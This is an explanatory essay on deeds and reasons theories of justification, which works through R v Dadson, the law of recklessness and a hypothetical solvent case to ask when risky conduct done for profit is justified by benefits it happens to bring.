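# Deeds and reasons theories of justification for risky conduct

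## The dispute and the terms it uses

In criminal law and moral philosophy, a justification is a ground for holding that an ordinarily wrong act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Deeds theories and reasons theories are rival accounts of what justification requires. They disagree about people who don't know that the circumstances favour what they do, or who know it but act for some other purpose. The disagreement matters when someone endangers other people for profit or fame and also does some good. Lawyers usually begin with the English case *R v Dadson* (1850).

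Dadson was a constable assigned to watch a copse from which thieves had been taking wood. He carried a loaded gun. A man came out of the copse with stolen wood, ignored Dadson's calls to stop and ran. Dadson had no other means of stopping him, so he shot him in the leg. Smith (1989) explains in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* that the court assumed a constable could lawfully wound an escaping felon (someone guilty of a crime in the more serious class) in order to arrest him. Under the Larceny Act 1827, however, stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for the same offence. This thief did, so he was a felon, but Dadson did not know that when he fired.

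The prosecution charged Dadson with unlawfully shooting at the man with intent to cause him grievous bodily harm. Erle J, the trial judge, told the jury that a felony Dadson did not know about gave him no justification. The jury convicted him, and the judges who then considered the point of law thought the conviction was right.

Dadson shot a man whom the law allowed him to shoot, although given everything he knew, the law forbade it. The theories differ over which of these facts decides whether the shooting was justified. On the deeds theory, conduct is justified if the balance of harm and benefit favours it, whatever the agent's reasons. On the reasons theory, conduct is justified only if the agent acts for a reason that justifies it. So if the law's permission to shoot felons fairly reflected the balance of harm and benefit, Dadson was justified on the deeds theory but not on the reasons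 theory.

The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued from 1953 onwards that the judges were wrong. If they were right, he said, a British soldier who kills an enemy in action, believing that he is killing his own drill-sergeant, is guilty of murder, which is preposterous. Smith agreed that this result would be preposterous but denied that it followed from the judges' view. Murder is the killing of a person "under the Queen's peace", and an enemy soldier making war is not such a person, so the murder charge fails before any question of defences arises. In Dadson's case the only element in doubt was whether he shot "unlawfully", and calling the shooting lawful because the man was a felon assumes the point in dispute.

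That reply depends on a peculiarity in the definition of murder. Smith also gives the example of a public hangman who hangs a condemned man without waiting for authority, unaware that it was given a moment before. The condemned man was presumably under the Queen's peace, so this case requires deciding whether an authority unknown to the hangman makes the hanging lawful. Smith thought that such questions are matters of policy that logic cannot settle. He considered the judges' choice in *Dadson* reasonable because it is pure chance whether the justifying facts exist, and their existence makes the agent's conduct no better. Others have made stronger claims for the rule. Christopher (1995) titled his paper *Unknowing Justification and the Logical Necessity of the Dadson Principle*, asserting the logical necessity that Smith denied.

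The modern dispute dates from a 1975 exchange between two American scholars in the *UCLA Law Review*. Paul Robinson published *A Theory of Justification*, and George Fletcher replied with *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*. The labels came later. In *Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson (1996) compared the "deeds" theory with the "reasons" theory and defended the deeds theory as more just. Westen (2018) surveyed the debate in *Unwitting Justification* and found theorists still offering variations on the 1975 arguments, although he doubted that any of them could document a real instance other than *Dadson*.

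### Reasons, excuses and blame

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent knows of it. A motivating reason is a consideration for which the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But if the government imposes the tax because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, its motivating reason is the shares. The children's health is still a good reason for the tax, but nobody acted on it. A motivating reason need not be a fact. Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened, so he has a motivating reason but no normative reason.

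Normative reasons can also conflict. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to. Whether telling it is justified, all things considered, depends on which reason is stronger. Deeds theorists and reasons theorists can agree on this, but they disagree about whether the stronger reason justifies an agent who did not act for that reason.

Someone who pleads a justification claims that the act was right or permissible, while someone who pleads an excuse concedes that it was wrong but denies that he should answer for it. A gaoler who detains a prisoner on the orders of a court is justified. A nine-year-old who stabs his playmate is excused, because English law fixes the age of criminal responsibility at ten. The difference used to matter to defendants, because until 1828 a person who had killed excusably, for example by misadventure, escaped conviction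 but forfeited his goods. Now the defendant goes free in either case. Many theorists hold that the difference still affects what other people may do, so that a man may fight off the child with the knife but the prisoner may not fight off the gaoler.

Some theorists add that justifying facts protect even an agent who is unaware of them, whereas excusing facts do not. Smith tested the claim about excuses with a man who is about to throw a brick through an enemy's window. A gunman behind him orders him to throw it or die. The man is hard of hearing, notices nothing and throws the brick out of spite. He cannot plead duress, since the threat had no effect on his will. The reasons theorist wants to treat justification in the same way. But Smith also pointed out that not every excuse works like duress, since a nine-year-old who believes that he is ten still escapes conviction. So we cannot infer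 from the classification of a defence whether the agent must know the facts behind it, and the deeds theorist needs a further argument that justifying facts protect an unaware agent.

The other distinction is between wrongdoing and culpability. Wrongdoing, on the usual account, consists of the harms and risky acts that the criminal law exists to prevent. Culpability is the agent's blameworthiness, which depends on the agent's state of mind. Westen describes a marksman at a target range who hits the bullseye and kills a child who has secretly hidden behind it. The marksman has done a terrible thing but is not to blame. By contrast, a man who shoots at a rival out of jealousy is very much to blame, even if he misses and hurts nobody. Deeds theorists hold that bad motives affect only culpability, not whether the act was permissible. Reasons theorists reply that the agent's reasons also bear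 on whether he did wrong.

### Where the theories part company

Whether the facts favour an act is one question, and whether the agent believes that they do is another. Together they give four cases.

| | The agent believes that the facts favour the act | The agent does not believe that they do |
|---|---|---|
| **The facts favour the act** | Deeds theory: justified. Reasons theory: justified, if the agent acts for those facts. | *The unwitting agent.* Deeds theory: justified. Reasons theory: not justified. |
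| **The facts do not favour the act** | *The mistaken agent.* Deeds theory: not justified, but perhaps excused. Reasons theory: justified on some versions, if the belief is reasonable. | Not justified on either theory. |

Dadson is the unwitting agent, who does what the facts favour without knowing those facts. Theorists call his situation unwitting justification. Westen defines it more strictly. The agent must actually harm someone, and must do so intentionally, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The harm must be proportionate and necessary to prevent either an imminent harm by the victim or some greater evil, and the agent must be unaware that this is even likely. Westen adds that the phrase only names the situation and does not presuppose that such an agent is justified.

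Most Western legal systems agree with the judges in *Dadson*, according to the encyclopedia entry *Justification*. The entry gives the example of a patient who hits his doctor, perhaps from anger about the fee, just as the doctor is about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. The patient had an excellent reason to hit the doctor, but he could not act on it because he did not know of it. *Justification* concludes that he committed an unjustified assault.

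A deeds theorist need not let such people off. Westen, who takes Robinson's side, borrows a case from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff in which Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she does not like his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it. Westen argues that Jill is guilty of attempted murder on either theory, because she did everything she could to kill a man without justification. The theories differ on whether she is also guilty of murder. The answer can change her sentence, since legal systems punish at least some failed attempts less severely than completed crimes. A deeds theorist who calls the killing justified means only that it was, on balance, the better outcome for Jill to bring about, and can still think very badly of her.

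The mistaken agent is in the opposite position. In the early 1980s two police officers shot and seriously injured Stephen Waldorf in the street because they took him for an armed and dangerous fugitive. He was unarmed and innocent. At their trial for attempted murder the officers said they had fired in self-defence, and the prosecution conceded that their mistake was genuine. The judge told the jury to consider the situation as it had appeared to the officers, and they were acquitted. On a deeds theory the officers had at most an excuse, because nothing about Waldorf favoured shooting him.

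Reasons theorists disagree about this case because they disagree about what reasons are. Suppose a host offers his guests a cake without knowing it is poisoned. Perspectivists hold that what an agent has reason to do depends partly on what he knows and believes, so the host may be justified in offering the cake. Objectivists hold that only the facts count, so the host was reasonable but not justified. A reasons theorist who is also a perspectivist can therefore call the officers justified, and English common law and American legislation have likewise tended to group mistaken self-defence with actual self-defence. The encyclopedia entry takes the stricter view that justification requires both the justifying facts and an agent who acts in response to them, which would give the officers an excuse at most. So all reasons theorists disagree with the deeds theory about the unwitting agent, but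 only some disagree with it about the mistaken one.

The table's columns cover what the agent believes but not why he acts. A person can believe that an act will do great good and yet do it purely for the money. Such an agent knows of the normative reason but has a different motivating reason, like the government with its shares. He is neither unwitting nor mistaken, and agents like him are far more common than agents like Dadson.

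### Recklessness

Even if actual cases of unwitting justification are as rare as Westen supposes, the dispute matters in practice for conduct that endangers people, because recklessness is consciously taking a substantial risk of harm to others without justification. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a model statute from which many American states have drawn, a person is reckless when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, considering the nature and purpose of his conduct and the circumstances known to him.

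English law reached a similar formula in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged eleven and twelve, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire had spread to the buildings. The House of Lords quashed their convictions. It held that a defendant causes criminal damage recklessly only if he realises that the damage might happen and if, "in the circumstances known to him", taking that chance is unreasonable.

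Awareness of the risk is therefore not enough for recklessness. A surgeon may know that an operation has a one in ten chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. She consciously takes a substantial risk, but she is not reckless, because the risk is worth taking. A driver who ran the same risk with a pedestrian's life in order to win a bet would be reckless. Only the driver's risk is "unjustifiable", or "unreasonable", and nobody can apply either word without some view about which benefits to weigh against the danger. One might count every benefit that the act in fact offered, only the benefits that the agent knew about, or only those for which he acted. Choosing among these means taking a position in the dispute between deeds and reasons theories. Every judgement of recklessness involves such a choice, although it goes unnoticed in easy cases like the surgeon's, where every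 position gives the same verdict.

The legal wording gives only partial guidance. The phrase "in the circumstances known to him" in *R v G* counts against a pure deeds theory, since a benefit the defendant did not know about can hardly make his risk reasonable in the circumstances he knew. In the Model Penal Code, the similar phrase appears in the sentence about gross deviation, and it is less clear that it also governs whether the risk was unjustifiable. The Code's reference to the "purpose" of the conduct might support a reasons theory, but the word could mean what an activity is for, as surgery is for healing, rather than why this particular surgeon took it up. Neither text settles whether a defendant may rely on a benefit that he knew about but did not care about. Westen writes mainly about people who harm others intentionally or knowingly, but he believes that the moral issues are the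 same when the agent is reckless.

Companies that develop advanced AI expose other people to risk, and they defend this by citing benefits such as curing disease. If the benefits are real but the developers act for profit or prestige, do the benefits justify the risk?

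## Choosing when and from whose information to weigh the risk

On a deeds theory, whether conduct is justified depends on the balance of harm and benefit. When the harm is only a risk, that balance depends on which information one uses to assess it, so two deeds theorists can disagree about the same case.

In a hypothetical example, the solvent case, a company sells an industrial solvent for profit. The fumes expose 1,000,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each, which makes 10 expected deaths. The fumes also destroy a parasite that would otherwise have killed 500 people. By assumption, profit alone would not justify the risk, but releasing the solvent to save the 500 would.

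Suppose that the fumes kill only people with a rare enzyme deficiency, and that ten of the million have it. Someone who knew everybody's genes would say that ten particular people will die and that the other 999,990 are in no danger. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is right only for someone who knows how common the deficiency is but not who has it. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, makes the general point that a risk exists only for someone who looks ahead with imperfect knowledge, since an omniscient observer would know whether the harm will occur.

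"The objective balance" of harm and benefit could therefore mean either the deaths and rescues that actually follow or their odds, judged beforehand on good evidence.

### Three standpoints

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the alternatives in *On What Matters*, and *not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

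When we apply the last definition to risk, we should use the belief that the evidence supports about how likely each death is. The evidence about the solvent gives nobody a decisive reason to believe that any particular person will die, but if we therefore assumed that each of the million will survive, we would leave the expected deaths out of the balance. The fact-relative balance counts the harms and benefits that the act actually produces. The evidence-relative balance multiplies each possible harm or benefit by the probability that the evidence available at the time supports. The belief-relative balance uses the probabilities that the agent assigned, however carelessly.

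Benefits need the same treatment. If the evidence had given the solvent only a 10% chance of destroying the parasite, the expected number of lives saved would be 50, and the evidence-relative balance would be 40 lives in favour of release. It would still have been 40 if the parasite had then survived. (Whether a 10% chance of saving 500 people would justify the release is a further question, since the assumption above concerns a certain rescue.)

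"Available" is ambiguous too. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what it would be wrong to do given the evidence available from what would be wrong given the evidence available *to the agent*. A rival's secret test results are available to the rival but not to the company. A paper in a public journal is harder to classify if nobody at the company has read it. If only what the company has read counts, it could make its conduct easier to justify by not looking for dangers, so it seems better to include whatever a reasonable inquiry would have found. But the same rule applied to benefits would credit the company with good news it never read, so anyone who applies the rule only to dangers needs a reason for the difference.

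The magazine article also objects to judging an act "given only" some of the facts. Whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it under duress. Given only the fact that she promised, the article argues, there is no answer to what she ought to do, and imagining a world that contains only that fact does not supply one. The objection has less force against judgements of risk. Someone who weighs a risk on limited evidence assigns probabilities to what he does not know, rather than pretending that nothing else is true. He needs background knowledge to do this, such as how often people extract promises by threats, so the "evidence available" has to include it.

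### The solvent case in five variants

The company's knowledge and motives can vary while the solvent's effects stay the same, but in every variant the company knows about the danger. The table shows the balance in lives, with a plus sign where it favours release. It leaves out the profit, which by assumption cannot outweigh the ten deaths.

| Variant | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
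|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody could have known of the benefit. | +490 | −10 | −10 |
| 2. Published evidence showed the benefit, but the company had not read it. | +490 | +490 on all published evidence; −10 on the evidence the company had read | −10 |
| 3. The company knew of the benefit but would have gone ahead anyway. | +490 | +490 | +490 |
| 4. The company knew of the benefit, and needed both the profit and the benefit to go ahead. | +490 | +490 | +490 |
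| 5. The company knew of the benefit and would have gone ahead without the profit. | +490 | +490 | +490 |

In variant 1 the company is in Dadson's position, because the facts favour what it does but neither it nor anyone else has grounds for thinking so. Whether the balance is favourable in variant 1 depends on the standpoint chosen, and in variant 2 it also depends on whose evidence one counts. The choice makes no difference in variants 3, 4 and 5, because the company knows everything relevant. The companies in those three variants differ only in their motives, which may matter to a reasons theorist but not to a deeds theorist.

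The table assumes that the company decides once, at the time of release. Suppose instead that in variant 1 scientists discover the effect on the parasite when half the deaths and half the rescues are still to come. The evidence-relative balance of the original decision remains −10. But the company must now decide whether to keep selling, and the evidence for that decision includes the benefit. Continuing would cause 5 expected deaths and save 250 people, a balance of +245. Likewise, a company that released a product on good evidence of its safety cannot rely on that evidence for sales it makes after learning of a danger.

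### Robinson's prohibited risks

As a deeds theorist, Robinson wants the law to define which risks are forbidden without referring to the state of mind of the person who takes them. He argues that a criminal code must both inform citizens in advance what they may not do and guide courts in judging those who did it. For risks, informing citizens requires a definition of a prohibited risk, and guiding courts requires a test of when someone's disregard of a risk, or inattention to it, is culpable. The Model Penal Code has only the test of culpability. When a jury acquits a defendant of recklessness, it may have thought the risk acceptable, or it may have thought the risk forbidden but this defendant not blameworthy enough, so the public cannot tell from the acquittal whether others may take the same risk.

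Robinson therefore proposes a separate definition. A prohibited risk is a substantial and unjustified risk of causing something that the criminal law forbids, such as a death. A risk is substantial and unjustified if a reasonable person's standard of care would rule out creating it, given its nature, degree and circumstances. This assessment includes benefits. In Robinson's example, the dangers of dynamite may be justified for building a hospital but not for entertaining an explosives club. Someone who creates no prohibited risk would not be liable for a risk-creation offence, but might be liable for an attempt.

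Robinson illustrates the difference with a driver who passes a school. A sign allows 50 miles per hour when the children are indoors and 30 when they are out for recess. The driver believes they are outside and drives at 50 anyway. In fact they are in class, but he hits and kills a pupil who has skipped school. Under the Model Penal Code, Robinson says, the driver is guilty of manslaughter because he consciously disregarded the risk as he understood it. Under Robinson's proposal, he created no prohibited risk and is guilty of an attempt at most. Robinson reasons that driving fast past children at play raises the expected number of injuries, whereas merely believing that one is doing so does not. He would treat an agent who is unaware of justifying facts in the same way, so the company in variant 1 would be liable for an attempt at most.

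This proposal still leaves open whose probabilities determine the risk. Robinson mentions two possible observers, one who knows everything a human being can know and a reasonable person who has observed the surroundings and events up to that moment. His definition refers to a reasonable person without specifying what that person knows. In the school example, the observer has to know that the children are in class, or else driving at 50 would be a prohibited risk. But the observer must not know that a truant is about to be in the car's path, or else the death would be certain. Robinson does not explain why the observer should know the first fact but not the second.

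The solvent case raises the same difficulty. A deeds theorist may want to say that in variant 1 the company imposed a 1 in 100,000 risk on each person and that saving 500 lives justified it. This claim requires an observer who knows how the solvent affects the parasite, which nobody could have known, but does not know who has the enzyme deficiency. Weighing expected deaths gives the same result here as weighing actual deaths, because ten deaths were likely and ten occurred, but the results will differ where luck plays a larger part.

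Ferzan (2012), in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, accuses Robinson of changing standpoints between doctrines. In her first case, Alex runs a red light to get a vomiting passenger to hospital, but she is only hung over. In the second, Darryl shoots Carl, who is lifting a knife to throw at him but would have changed his mind. In the third, Ellen is jogging at night when Fred runs up behind her and grabs her arm. She stabs him, but he was only trying to return her keys. All three act as a reasonable person would on the evidence, though the facts made their acts unnecessary. Yet on Ferzan's reading, Robinson permits what Alex and Darryl do but holds that Ellen acted wrongly and has only an excuse. Ferzan concludes that a rule of conduct must either allow for reasonable mistakes or not.

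Robinson could dispute this reading of Alex's case. In the school example he judges the driver by where the children really are, so he might likewise judge Alex by how ill the passenger really is. Alex would then be in Ellen's position. Darryl's case would still be different because Carl's change of mind lay in the future, and even a very well-informed observer might not have been able to predict it. But on this view Robinson would have to say that a driver who rushes an apparently dying woman to hospital has created a prohibited risk, which fits badly with a definition based on what a reasonable person would do.

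Ferzan also associates the evidence-relative standpoint with reasons theorists, since they usually require the agent's belief to be reasonable. This conflates two choices, because one can weigh harms and benefits by the evidence and still disregard why the agent acted. An evidence-relative deeds theorist would count the 500 lives in variant 3 even though the company did not care about them. So Robinson could give up the fact-relative standpoint and remain a deeds theorist, but he would lose one of his arguments, that bystanders should help only people whom the facts justify.

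### "Circumstances known to him"

Legal definitions of recklessness also specify the standpoint from which to weigh a risk. Robinson thinks the Model Penal Code's phrase "the circumstances known to him" governs whether a risk counts as unjustifiable. On his reading, the risk an actor must disregard to be reckless is the risk as it appears from the circumstances he knows.

Robinson tests this reading with the example of a law professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv. The professor has seen television reports of what looks like a war zone, but he is anxious to attend. On arrival he learns that all the violence is in Ramallah and that his children were never in danger. Robinson says the professor is guilty of reckless endangerment under the Code, and he regards this as a defect because he assumes most people would not want to convict. But if we use the actor's information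 to judge how great the danger was, it is hard to see why we should use someone else's to judge how great the benefit was.

English law is more explicit. The test in *R v G*, summarised in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, applies the same phrase directly to whether taking the risk was unreasonable. Under the Australian federal definition, set out in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, whether taking the risk is unjustifiable is likewise judged "having regard to the circumstances known to him or her". On a literal reading of both tests, the 500 lives count in variants 3, 4 and 5 but not in variants 1 and 2, so the company in variant 2 cannot rely on a paper it did not read.

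This is close to the belief-relative standpoint but not identical to it, because nobody can know something false. If a company wrongly believes that its solvent kills a parasite, that benefit is not among the circumstances known to it. The tests also do not adopt the agent's values. The court decides whether the risk was unreasonable, so a driver's sincere belief that a bet is worth a pedestrian's life does not justify the risk.

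The reasoning in *R v G* supports one half of this rule better than the other. The Law Gazette's summary includes the principle that it is neither moral nor just to convict a defendant, least of all a child, because of a danger that someone else would have noticed and he did not. This is a reason not to hold other people's information against a defendant, but it does not explain why he should be unable to use it in his favour, as the company in variant 2 would like to. The wording excludes both uses, and a deeds theorist can fairly ask for a separate argument for excluding the second.

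### Judging a gamble by how it turned out

The strict fact-relative standpoint has an awkward consequence for risky conduct. Suppose that the solvent has no effect on any parasite, and that 100 companies, all acting for profit and on the same evidence, sell it to 10,000 people each. If the ten people with the enzyme deficiency are scattered at random among the customers, about 90 companies will kill nobody and about ten will kill at least one person. On the actual facts, the balance favours what the 90 did, because they made a profit and killed nobody, but it is against what the other ten did. Yet all 100 did the same thing, and none could have found out beforehand which group it would be in. The initial assumption that profit does not justify the risk applied to all of them.

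Knowing the outcome also distorts people's estimates of the risk. Robinson cites a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff as showing that people substantially overestimate how likely a harm was once it has happened. A jury trying one of the ten unlucky companies may therefore believe that the risk was greater than 1 in 100,000. Robinson worries that this will lead to convictions even where the risk was low enough to be lawful. So anyone who judges a risk after the event should first establish what the evidence showed at the time, including for the companies that killed nobody.

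Several philosophers have rejected the fact-relative standpoint for moral obligation generally. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, rejects both the view that we ought to bring about the most actual value and the view that we ought to do what we *believe* will bring about the most actual value. He defends a version of the view that we ought to bring about the most expected value. Holly Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, discusses Zimmerman's later statement of the dispute, in which the Objective View is that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if it is his best option.

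A standard example shows why one might reject the first and third views. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and floodwater is rising. If the rescuer does nothing, ten will die. If he blocks the shaft they are in, all will live, but if he blocks the other one, all will drown. He thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. Blocking either one gives 50 expected deaths and doing nothing gives 10, so he should plainly do nothing. But he knows that doing nothing is not in fact the best option, because blocking the right shaft would save everyone. If he tried to maximise his chance of doing what is in fact best, he would block a shaft and take an even chance of killing a hundred people.

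*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) reports a reply from a book on the subject by Peter Graham, who defends the fact-relative view. Graham argues that wrongs come in degrees, and that a conscientious person will choose an act that is certain to be a minor wrong rather than risk a much graver one. Graham's rescuer therefore does nothing. By the same reasoning, a conscientious company would not risk a grave wrong by selling the solvent for profit. A defender of the fact-relative view can add that the 90 lucky companies are as culpable as the ten unlucky ones, because culpability depends on what they thought they were doing.

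Graham also appeals to advice. A bystander who knows that the miners are in the first shaft will tell the rescuer that he ought to block it, and this seems to answer the rescuer's own question about what he ought to do. *What's at Stake* objects that people with incomplete information give advice in the same way. A bystander might have evidence that the miners are 95% likely to be in the first shaft. Blocking it would then give 5 expected deaths instead of 10, and she could properly advise the rescuer to block it, even if the miners turned out to be in the second. The practice of giving advice shows that better evidence improves an answer, but not that only the full facts can make an answer correct.

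The same essay suggests that little may be left to dispute. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how well things really go, and she should decide what to do by the evidence because that gives her the best prospect of things going well. It also suggests that "wrong" may not be a good word for how things really go, since we do not usually think of wrongness as coming in degrees. Graham (2024) continues to argue from the same starting point in *Subjectivism and the morally conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly*, basing his case against subjectivism on the conscientious person's main concern.

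The evidence at the time of the decision is the better standard for deciding whether someone was justified in endangering others. It gives the same verdict on all 100 companies, and they could have applied it before they sold anything. The facts still matter for other purposes, such as deciding who needs compensation and whether we should be glad that the solvent was released. The agent's beliefs matter most for culpability. A deeds theorist who accepts the evidence-relative standard can no longer claim that the company in variant 1 was justified, but can still say this of the companies that knew of the benefit and were indifferent to it.

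## Testing the deed: does a favourable balance justify it?

A favourable balance is not enough to justify a deed, because some of the danger may have contributed nothing to the benefit. A deeds theorist should therefore first list the harms and benefits, then ask whether the risk was necessary for the benefit and whether a less dangerous course would have achieved it, and finally compare the remaining harms and benefits.

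### Applying the test

The list should contain only the differences the conduct made. If a harmless treatment was about to save 400 of the 500 people the parasite threatened, the solvent company can claim credit for only 100. Each entry should include its probability, based on the evidence available when the company decided.

The necessity condition requires the risk to contribute to the benefit. Westen describes a shopkeeper who shoots at a fleeing shoplifter, knowing that the law forbids it, and misses. The shooting brings the police, who notice a fire in a nearby apartment house and call the fire department in time to save many families. Suppose instead that the bullet had killed the shoplifter. The balance of lives would still favour the shooting. But if the noise brought the police, the death did nothing to save the families, so their rescue cannot justify the killing.

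We can also use the necessity condition to divide a business decision into parts. Suppose the parasite lives only in one wet region, home to 200,000 of the million people exposed to the solvent. Selling there causes 2 expected deaths and saves 500 people, while selling everywhere else causes 8 expected deaths and saves nobody. The company's total is still a net 490 lives saved, but only the sales in that region meet the condition.

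Even a risk that contributes to the benefit may be larger than it has to be. Suppose a cheap mask would cut each customer's risk to a tenth and leave the effect on the parasite unchanged. Selling the solvent with masks to the whole million would cause 1 expected death instead of 10. A company that sells without masks can still point to a large surplus of lives saved, but leaving out the masks adds nine expected deaths and saves only the price of the masks.

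In *Replies*, Steinhoff (2018) argues that a theory based on net harm cannot explain why necessity matters. Suppose a man is about to kill ten innocent people, and a defender can stop him either by knocking him down with a punch or by shooting him dead. Shooting him would kill one guilty person and save ten innocent ones, so it would prevent more harm than it caused. Yet shooting him is plainly unjustified if a punch would stop him.

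The objection succeeds against anyone who compares the shooting only with doing nothing. Robinson's formula, that an act is justified when it causes no net societal harm, suggests that comparison. But a deeds theorist can also compare the shooting with the punch, which would have saved as many people with one fewer death. So the necessity condition follows from comparing harms and benefits, as long as the comparison includes the agent's other options.

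Including every option would make the test very demanding, since a company could nearly always do something safer at some cost. A sensible limit is to require the agent to take a safer course unless its cost is out of proportion to the danger it removes. A million masks at £1 each would prevent nine expected deaths for about £111,000 per death, so the company should supply them. If the only safer course were a £10 billion sealed delivery system that prevented the same nine deaths, the cost would exceed £1.1 billion per death, and the company could reasonably refuse. The test does not specify where to draw the line between these figures, which is a question of value.

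### Why the comparison need not be utilitarian

If the company sells only in the wet region and supplies masks, it causes 0.2 expected deaths and saves 500 people. Even a surplus this large does not necessarily justify the conduct. Westen points out that a rule that simply minimised total unhappiness would allow a surgeon to take a healthy person's organs by force to save five dying patients. He thinks the comparison must also take account of whether the harm is morally wrongful, whether the agent acts or merely fails to act, and how the harm comes about. For example, many people believe that one may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five, but may not push a man in front of it to stop it.

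These factors could change the verdict on the solvent even if the numbers stayed the same. The fumes kill as a side effect, and the company gains nothing from the deaths. If it had killed ten people for a compound in their blood that cured 500 others, it would have used them as the surgeon uses the healthy patient, and the same surplus would not justify the killings.

It also matters whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit. Suppose the 500 deaths from the parasite would fall at random among the million people exposed to the fumes. Each of them then escapes a 1 in 2,000 chance of death by accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance, so each has reason to welcome the solvent. If the 500 live in another country, the million bear the risk only for other people's benefit. A utilitarian treats these two cases alike, but a deeds theorist can require a larger benefit, or consent, in the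 second.

Westen adds that an act can be justified even if the evil it causes is as great as the evil it prevents. He takes a case from the philosopher Jonathan Quong in which a parent diverts a trolley from his trapped child and thereby kills a stranger on the side track. One person dies either way. Quong and Steinhoff think the parent may divert the trolley, and Westen is inclined to agree. He argues that the state has no preference between equal harms, so it would be unjust to punish someone who had to choose one.

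A deeds theorist who counts such factors must avoid reintroducing the agent's purposes, which she can do by looking at causes. The man in front of the trolley stops it with his body, and the surgeon needs the healthy patient's organs, whatever either agent has in mind. The ten people killed by the fumes play no part in destroying the parasite.

### Telling the public what it may do

Robinson argued in 1996 that the deeds theory gives results that are more just and closer to people's intuitions than those of the reasons theory. He and the psychologist John Darley tested the claim about intuitions in experiments. He also argued that the deeds theory helps lawmakers tell the public how to behave. He thought it would separate questions that the reasons theory combines, even if the two theories always led to the same verdicts.

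As with prohibited risks, Robinson (2009) wants to distinguish rules for citizens, such as "You may hit if you are being attacked" (in Ferzan's summary), from rules for courts, such as an excuse for someone who only thought he was under attack. If courts call both the person who was attacked and the person who was mistaken justified, a citizen who reads about the cases cannot tell which conduct the law allows. *Objective Versus Subjective Justification* therefore proposes that an act is justified if it complies with the rule that we want people to follow in future.

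The argument works well for the mistaken agent. If a court declares the officers who shot Stephen Waldorf justified, it may seem to say that police may shoot innocent, unarmed men. If it declares them excused, nobody will take the shooting as an example to follow.

It works less well for the unwitting agent. In an example of Westen's, Jack maliciously sets fire to Jane's cornfield, unaware that a forest fire is approaching. The burnt field stops the forest fire, which would otherwise have destroyed the field and the nearby town. If the town's firefighters had burned the field to stop the fire, people would have celebrated them as heroes. Robinson can say that we want people to burn the field the next time this happens, so Jack's act complied with the right rule.

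But a reasons theorist can announce that people may burn a field in order to stop a forest fire, which gives future firefighters all the guidance they need. People can use a permission to guide their conduct only if they know that its conditions are met. Jack could not have used this one because he did not know about the forest fire. The need to inform the public is a reason to state the conditions clearly in advance, but it does not determine whether someone who met them by accident should benefit.

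### Who may help and who may resist

Robinson's other main argument is that the deeds theory gives the correct results for people who assist or resist someone who is justified without knowing it. Schopp (1993), in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*, reports a test case from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt. Ann attacks Ben out of hatred, unaware that he is setting a bomb in a crowded place. A passer-by who has seen the bomb may surely help Ann hold Ben down, and Ben has no right to fight them off.

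Ferzan gives an example on Robinson's behalf in which the facts are reversed. Betty reasonably but mistakenly believes that Carla is attacking her. Donald, who can see that Carla is harmless, should not throw Betty a weapon, however reasonable her mistake. In both cases, what a well-informed bystander may do depends on the facts, not on the beliefs of the person he might help.

A reasons theorist can accept all this without calling Ann justified. The passer-by who has seen the bomb has his own justification, because he is trying to stop the explosion. He therefore does not need the argument, made in the textbook chapter *Justification versus Excuse*, that a person who helps with a justified act should go free because he is an accomplice in something lawful. A helper needs that argument only if he, like Ann, knows nothing of the bomb and joins in because he hates Ben, and whether that helper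 is justified is as controversial as whether Ann is.

Ben's position does not settle the question either, because a reasons theorist can say that he lost his right to resist when he began to set the bomb. Steinhoff takes this view of Earl, whom Jill shoots because she dislikes his nose. By preparing to murder a rival, Steinhoff argues, Earl forfeited his right not to be killed, even though Jill was not justified in killing him.

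People endangered by a risky business have usually not forfeited any rights. According to the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, Western legal systems generally allow self-defence only against unlawful force, so a person may not fight back against a valid arrest. Applied strictly, this rule would mean that nobody may resist a justified risk. Westen describes a man who, on the governor's orders, starts to breach a levee to save hundreds of people in a town, although the flood will drown a farmer and his family. Westen assumes that the man is justified, but also that the farmer may shoot him to save the family. Society can allow this while hoping that the farmer misses.

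If Westen is right about the farmer, a customer who knew she had the enzyme deficiency might be entitled to block the solvent tanker even if the company was justified in sending it. We could not then argue that victims must submit to a risk because it is justified, or that it is unjustified because they may resist it.

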